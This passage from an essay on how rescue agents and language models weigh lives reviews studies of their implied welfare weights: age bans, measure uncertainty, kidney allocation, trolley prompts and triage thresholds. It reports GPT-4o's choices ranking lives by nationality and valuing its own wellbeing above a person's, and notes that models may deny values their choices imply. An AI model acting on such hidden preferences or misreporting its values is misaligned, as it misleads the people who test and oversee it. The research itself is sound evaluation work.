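One argument for such a ban appeals to human dignity. *Tod durch Algorithmus* (*Death by Algorithm*; von Ungern-Sternberg, 2019) describes the principles that nobody may be reduced to an object or an interchangeable quantity and that all people have equal worth. If the law let algorithms decide who lives, people might take this as official approval for valuing lives unequally. Chappell would reply that an agent can count the years someone stands to gain without ranking the person's worth. But the argument is partly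 about how people interpret the law, and an old woman whom a car has been programmed to hit may not find this distinction reassuring.

A ban also has practical advantages. It prevents the unequal errors described above and removes a reason to collect personal data. With a ban, nobody has to explain why age is acceptable but sex and income are not, even though all three predict remaining years.

If a ban made the agent use the survival measure in the two-victim case, then over 100 such emergencies the agent would save about 20 more people but about 2,000 fewer years of life. If the agent could save either victim for certain but not both, and tossed a coin, the ban would reduce the years of life saved by an average of 25 each time. The ban loses no years of life when the child is also easier to save.

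The hospital simulation by Herington and colleagues gives a more realistic figure. New York's guidelines, which ignore age, saved about 3,000 fewer years of life and about 16 fewer lives per thousand patients than priority by age band did. Part of that difference arises because age helps predict who will survive treatment.

A ban on using age even to predict injury could harm the old people it is meant to protect. The Munich planner gives an 80-year-old pedestrian and a 20-year-old the same harm score at the same speed, although the older one is more likely to be seriously injured. It therefore doesn't leave the older pedestrian more room to account for that risk. A designer could use age to predict injury and still count every serious injury equally. The European rules seem to allow this, since they forbid weighting people by their characteristics but require attention to vulnerability.

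### Doubt about which measure is right

Suppose the law allows either measure and the designer can't decide between survival and expected remaining life. She might give each a probability and have the agent maximise the weighted average. Going to the adult first saves 0.2 more people in expectation, and going to the child first saves 20.2 more years, so she also has to decide how many years on one measure equal one survivor on the other.

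If one survivor is equivalent to *k* years and the survival measure has a probability of *s*, the agent goes to the adult first when

0.2ks > 20.2(1 − s)

| Years equivalent to one survivor | Probability of the survival measure above which the adult goes first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 81% |
| 74 | 58% |
| 101 | 50% |

A designer who is 70% confident in the survival measure would therefore send the agent to the child if *k* is 24 and to the adult if *k* is 74. Neither measure determines the value of *k*. She could rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1, but that would be as arbitrary as rescaling people's welfare that way.

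An agent that follows the most probable measure needs no common scale, but its choice can depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she gives 40% probability to survival and 20% each to plain years, QALYs and WELLBYs, and the last three all favour the child. The agent goes to the adult because survival is the most probable single measure, even though she is 60% confident in measures that favour the child.

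The tipping ratio avoids the need for a common scale. The agent can report that the child should go first on any measure that makes his survival worth more than 1.4 times the adult's. The designer can then see which of the measures she takes seriously fall on each side:

- Below 1.4 are survival (1.0), McMahan's account with connection complete at 15 (1.26) and years discounted at 6% (1.30).
- Above 1.4 are years discounted at 3% (1.74) and undiscounted years (3.1).

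Since the measures support different options, she can add up the probabilities of the measures supporting each option and choose the option with the larger total. This ignores how much is at stake under each measure.

The agent needs only the chances of survival to calculate the ratio. Its estimates of these may still be wrong, but they are what it is best placed to estimate. With three victims, one ratio is not enough. The choice between helping one person and helping the other two depends on how the survival of each of the two compares with the survival of the first, so the agent would have to report which combinations of two ratios favour each act.

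## The weights implied by what people and language models choose

A language model has no written welfare formula, so researchers have to infer from its choices how much weight it gives one person's survival relative to another's. This implied weight is the relative value that would explain those choices.

In the two-victim case, a tester can find the weight by varying the odds. Suppose a model goes to the adult first when the child's chance if helped first is 0.3, where the tipping ratio is 3.5, and to the child first when that chance is 0.4, where the ratio is 2.3. These choices imply a weight on the child's survival between 2.3 and 3.5 times that on the adult's. This range includes 3.1, the weight given by counting remaining years, and rules out the survival measure. A single choice gives only a bound, so going to the child first at the original odds shows only that the model's weight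 for him is above 1.4.

### From choices to a rate of exchange

Models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so researchers usually fit a model of noisy choice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this in four steps:

1. They showed a language model two outcomes in words and made it pick the one it preferred. They asked again with the order swapped and pooled the answers.
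2. They treated the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of picking *x* over *y* is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They chose the means and variances that best matched the answers.
3. For each kind of good, such as lives in a particular country, they fitted a curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utilities of different quantities *N*.
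4. They read off the quantities at which two curves have the same height.

By this method, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. Remaining years of life can't explain that order, since Americans live longer on average than Pakistanis. In a second comparison, which measured wellbeing in QALYs, GPT-4o's choices put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Nobody has defined a year of full health for a language model, so it is hard to say what that comparison means.

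The exchange rate is a single number only if the two curves have the same slope. Suppose the utility of saving *N* people is ln(N) for one group and 0.5 × ln(N) + 1 for another. One life in the second group is then worth 2.7 in the first, but a hundred lives in the second are worth only 27 in the first. The logarithm also conflicts with the utilitarian sum, because it makes going from 10 survivors to 100 worth no more than going from 1 to 10. Mazeika and colleagues also offered gambles, and found that in larger models the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as it should if the numbers measure value. This is evidence against another explanation, that the curve might only show that a model distinguishes 10 from 20 about as reliably as 100 from 200.

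A fitted utility can also hide the fact that a model is choosing by lottery. Suppose a model picks the child 76% of the time when he has 74 years at stake and the adult has 24. It may be holding a lottery with chances proportional to the years at stake, which some readers of Broome would favour, or it may have a mild preference for the child and choose noisily. In the Bradley–Terry model, a chooser whose utility is the logarithm of years, with β at 1, picks the child with probability 74 / (74 + 24), the same as in the lottery. The two probabilities would match for any other numbers of years, so no number of such choices could distinguish the lottery from this noisy chooser.

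### Stable preferences, honest answers and neutral wording

The method assumes that stable preferences exist, and Mazeika and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. Across 500 outcomes and 23 models, larger models were more consistent, and the largest had cyclic preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*) less than 1% of the time. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore predict many of these models' answers, but they would often be wrong about a particular decision.

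People don't fit the assumption very well either. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a donated kidney. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six lacked confidence in some of their judgements. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Someone might, for example, favour patients under 40 and treat everyone older alike. A straight line fitted to that person's choices would wrongly predict that they favour a patient of 45 over one of 75.

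A stable preference should also hold when the task changes. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on real records from the American kidney waiting list. The models chose the best of 15 candidates in one task and ranked all 15 in the other. When the researchers left out blood type, height and weight, Gemini 2.0 Pro chose Black candidates less often in the first task but placed more of them high in its rankings in the second. Results from either task alone would have led a tester to the wrong conclusion about the other.

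It is harder to check whether a model is honest about its values. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly, even though its choices imply that it does. The choices seem the better guide to what the model would do, though they too are answers to hypothetical questions.

Wording causes the largest errors. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated an earlier study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The earlier study had named the problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich put that prompt and three variants to four OpenAI models, 100 times each. These are the results for GPT-4o:

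| Prompt | Pulls the lever | Refuses or gives no clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 69% |
| "No or Yes" instead of "Yes or No" | 14% | 72% |
| Situation described in full | 100% | 5% or less |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% | 5% or less |

The described version suggests that GPT-4o is far from indifferent between one death and five. An analyst who looked only at the original prompt and discarded the refusals might conclude that it is almost indifferent, because 14% of the answers favored pulling the lever and 17% were a clear no. Himmelreich argues that the request for personal advice triggered safety refusals, which are weak evidence of how a model values lives.

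Refusals don't fully explain these results. In the footbridge version, where saving the five requires pushing a man to his death, GPT-4o-mini endorsed pushing 92% of the time when asked whether it was permissible, but almost never on the other three prompts. The same model answered yes to the trolley question even after Himmelreich reversed the meanings of yes and no, so its perfect utilitarian score on the original prompt may reflect a tendency to answer yes.

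The answers also varied by date. With the same version of GPT-4o and the same prompt, the share in favour of pulling the lever was 30% on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's filters or servers. A weight measured last month may no longer describe the model in use.

### The Moral Machine as a human baseline

Researchers often judge models' choices against the Moral Machine, an online experiment about driverless cars that cannot avoid killing someone. It collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario offered two outcomes that could differ in nine ways: the victims' age, sex, social status, fitness, species and number, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve. Overall, participants preferred to spare the young.

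The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, the change in the probability of sparing a character when one attribute changes and the others vary as before. If people spared the young in 75% of otherwise balanced scenarios and the old in 25%, the effect of youth would be 0.5. This figure measures how consistently people favour the young, but not the rate at which they would trade old lives for young ones, because people who would spare one child over ten pensioners and people who use age only to break ties could both produce it.

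It is also a poor guide to what is right. The participants were volunteers on a website, and they judged cartoon-like cases with certain outcomes. Young characters had both lived less and had more years to come, so participants could have chosen to spare a child because they counted the years left, because they believed in fair innings, or simply because they were fond of children. The experiment also measured preferences about social status and fitness in the same way. Someone who thinks a car should spare the young because most people would has to explain why it shouldn't also follow the majority on whether to spare the rich or the slim.

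Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, measured how close language models come to the human averages. He put up to 10,000 such scenarios to 75 configurations of models, with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). He calculated the nine effects for each model and their overall distance from the human ones. The distance was proportional to model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, and the difference was greater among small models.

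Size explained only half of the variation, and Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of size for the commercial models. For the choice between an adult and a child, the bigger limitation is that the distance combines nine effects into one number. Suppose one model differs from people by 0.3 on the number of victims and 0.1 on age, and another by 0.1 on number and 0.2 on age. If they match people on everything else, the second is closer overall (0.22 against 0.32) but twice as far off on age. A model also scores better on this measure if it shares any human bias towards people of high status.

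### Age, drinking and dependents

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on choices that researchers had already put to people. In the first experiment, two patients needed the same kidney and differed in age (18 to 90), daily drinks before diagnosis (none to two) or number of dependents (none to two). Nine of the 14 pairs differed in only one of these. Each model went through the series 60 times.

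Like most people, the models generally chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker. They disagreed about dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer dependents. A utilitarian sum also counts the dependents' loss, so it would favour the patient with more if nothing else differed.

The models' answers were also far more uniform than people's. About 17% of human answers went against the majority for the pair, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of answers from each model. This uniformity makes implied weights hard to measure, because if a model always picks the younger patient, the tester can tell which weight is larger but not by how much.

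A second experiment tested trade-offs between age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (healthy or in remission from skin cancer). The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the ages, and two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the drinking and health. The tester can't assign a finite weight to a model like that with certainty, because they can't know whether a larger difference in health would have changed its choice.

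Training can change these patterns quickly. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more decisions from the same people. Training raised the share of decisions that the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77%. A simple decision tree predicted 78%. An implied weight therefore applies only to a particular version of a model, and training on a few thousand examples may be enough to change it.

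### Why some models toss a coin and others don't

When Dickerson and colleagues repeated the first experiment with the option of flipping a coin, the models seldom chose it. They also seldom chose alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". People expressed indecision much more often.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) found almost the opposite when it asked models and people to give a kidney to one of two patients or decide at random. One patient had damaged their health by smoking, drinking heavily or taking drugs, and had since stopped. The doctor expected both to have the same recovery and life expectancy. The 12 models, seven of which were run both with and without extended reasoning, chose to decide at random in 82.6% of trials. Among people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, 3.2% gave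 it to the other, and the rest chose to decide at random.

The models held the second patient responsible for the habit about as strongly as people did in a related experiment. But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9. A few models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient without the habit, and GPT-5.4-mini chose the patient with the habit about a fifth of the time.

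These two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Earlier kidney study | Later responsibility study |
|---|---|---|
| How the patients differ | Age, drinking or dependents, or several of these | A past habit only |
| Prospects after the transplant | Not stated | Stated to be equal |
| Other questions | None | Fairness, responsibility and fault |
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, mostly from 2025 and 2026 |
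| Leaving it to chance | Rare | 82.6% of trials |

Hosseini and colleagues use the first row to explain the conflict. They argue that age and dependents give a model an accepted reason to choose, whereas most models don't act on blame. The wording of the random option made little difference. In a smaller test, five models chose it in 79% of answers when it was labeled "decide randomly" and 74% when it was labeled "flip a coin". The format mattered more. The main experiment presented many scenarios in a single conversation, and random choice fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question separately.

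Their explanation is plausible but incomplete, because some pairs in the earlier study also differed only in drinking, and the models still rarely flipped a coin. The second row seems to matter here. Unless the prompt says that two patients have equal prospects, a model can treat drinking as a sign that the transplant may fail. If the prompt does say so, blame is the only remaining reason to count drinking against a patient. The models may also have changed. Llama 3.3 70B is the only one in both studies, and it was the most sensitive to the label of the chance option. Running the same models on both sets of cases, with and without the statement about equal prospects, would settle the question.

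A utilitarian can accept the models' answer of a coin toss. If two patients have the same chance of survival and the same years to gain, every welfare measure that depends on those facts gives a ratio of 1. People prefer the blameless patient because of their views about what patients deserve, which no welfare measure includes.

A model that chooses between patients at random may be declining to compare them rather than valuing them equally. A tester could check by slightly improving one patient's prospects, say from ten more years of life to eleven. If the model had judged the patients equal, it should now choose the one with eleven. If it still chose at random, it would be following some other rule, such as giving everyone the same chance.

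### Separating what a model expects from what it values

A choice depends on predictions as well as weights. If a model goes to the child in the two-victim case, it may put more weight on his survival, or it may predict a better chance of saving him than the one given in the prompt.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, dealt with this problem in emergency triage. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked in one query for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and in another for a recommendation. Let *k* be the cost of missing an emergency divided by the cost of a needless referral. A model that minimises expected cost refers a patient whose probability of an emergency, *p*, satisfies

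p × k > 1 − p

so *p* must be above 1 / (1 + k). The threshold is 50% when *k* is 1, 17% when it is 5 and 9% when it is 10. If a model refers patients to whom it gives a 20% probability but not those at 10%, its *k* is between 4 and 9.

The method can show whether poor decisions come from poor predictions. An earlier study had found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of other patients. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powers the service, and found that its probabilities separated emergencies from other cases very well. When they told the model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more needless referrals. They conclude that much of the failure came from leaving this priority unstated. But GPT-5-mini still missed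 more emergencies than its probabilities implied, so no single *k* fully explains its choices. They also couldn't examine the service itself, which has changed since the earlier study.

Without instructions, the implied *k* varied widely between models and even between reasoning settings of the same model. With instructions, the more capable GPT and DeepSeek models moved close to the ratio in the prompt. Two Claude models moved toward it but not as far.

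A designer could apply this to a rescue by telling a model to treat the child's survival as worth 3.1 times the adult's and asking it separately for each victim's chance of survival. She could then infer the ratio from the model's choices to check whether it followed the instruction. That would be safer than relying on the model's default weight. However, the probability a model states in one query may not be the one that influences its answer in another.

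### Youth or years

None of these studies separates a preference for the young from a preference for more years of life. The Moral Machine contrasts young people with old people, who differ in both age and expected years left. The kidney study includes pairs of patients described as differing only in age, but the younger patient can also expect to live longer and may be more likely to survive the operation. A further experiment by Dickerson and colleagues comes closest, because some of its patients differed in the years they were expected to gain. Models gave this difference more importance than people did. To separate the two preferences, an experiment has to vary age and expected years independently. Hosseini and colleagues held life expectancy fixed, but varied blame instead of age.

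Three pairs of victims would be enough to distinguish the main possibilities. The agent can save only one person in each pair and would be equally likely to succeed with either. Both victims have the same painless illness, which will kill them after the stated number of years, so being ill is not itself a reason to favour either of them.

| What the agent follows | Child of 6 with 24 years, or adult of 60 with 24 | Adult of 60 with 24 years, or adult of 60 with 12 | Child of 6 with 12 years, or adult of 60 with 24 |
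|---|---|---|---|
| Survival measure | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Expected remaining life | Tie | 24 years | Adult |
| Priority view (square root) | Child | 24 years | Child |
| McMahan's account, connection complete at 15 | Adult | 24 years | Adult |
| Always spare the younger | Child | Tie | Child |

Each row has a different pattern, so a consistent set of answers would point to one of the five. If the model prefers the child in the first pair, the tester could then measure how strongly by lowering the child's chance of survival until the model switches to the adult. With the adult's chance at 0.5, the square-root version of the priority view predicts a switch when the child's chance is about 0.23, and the logarithmic version predicts one at about 0.10. A model that counts only years should switch as soon as the child's chance drops below 0.5.

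Given the earlier results, the tester should describe each case in full, ask both what the agent should do and what is permissible, swap the order of the victims, and start a new conversation for every question. The tester should also let the model choose at random and report refusals separately. Asking the model to estimate each victim's chances and remaining years would show whether it had accepted the figures in the prompt. Three pairs, five levels of the odds, two wordings and two orders make 60 combinations, or 6,000 questions at 100 repetitions each. A sample of people should answer the same questions, since the human baseline has the same gap.

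The tester would also need to repeat the experiment on another date and with new models. The studies described here tested only models available by July 2026, so their results may not hold for newer ones.
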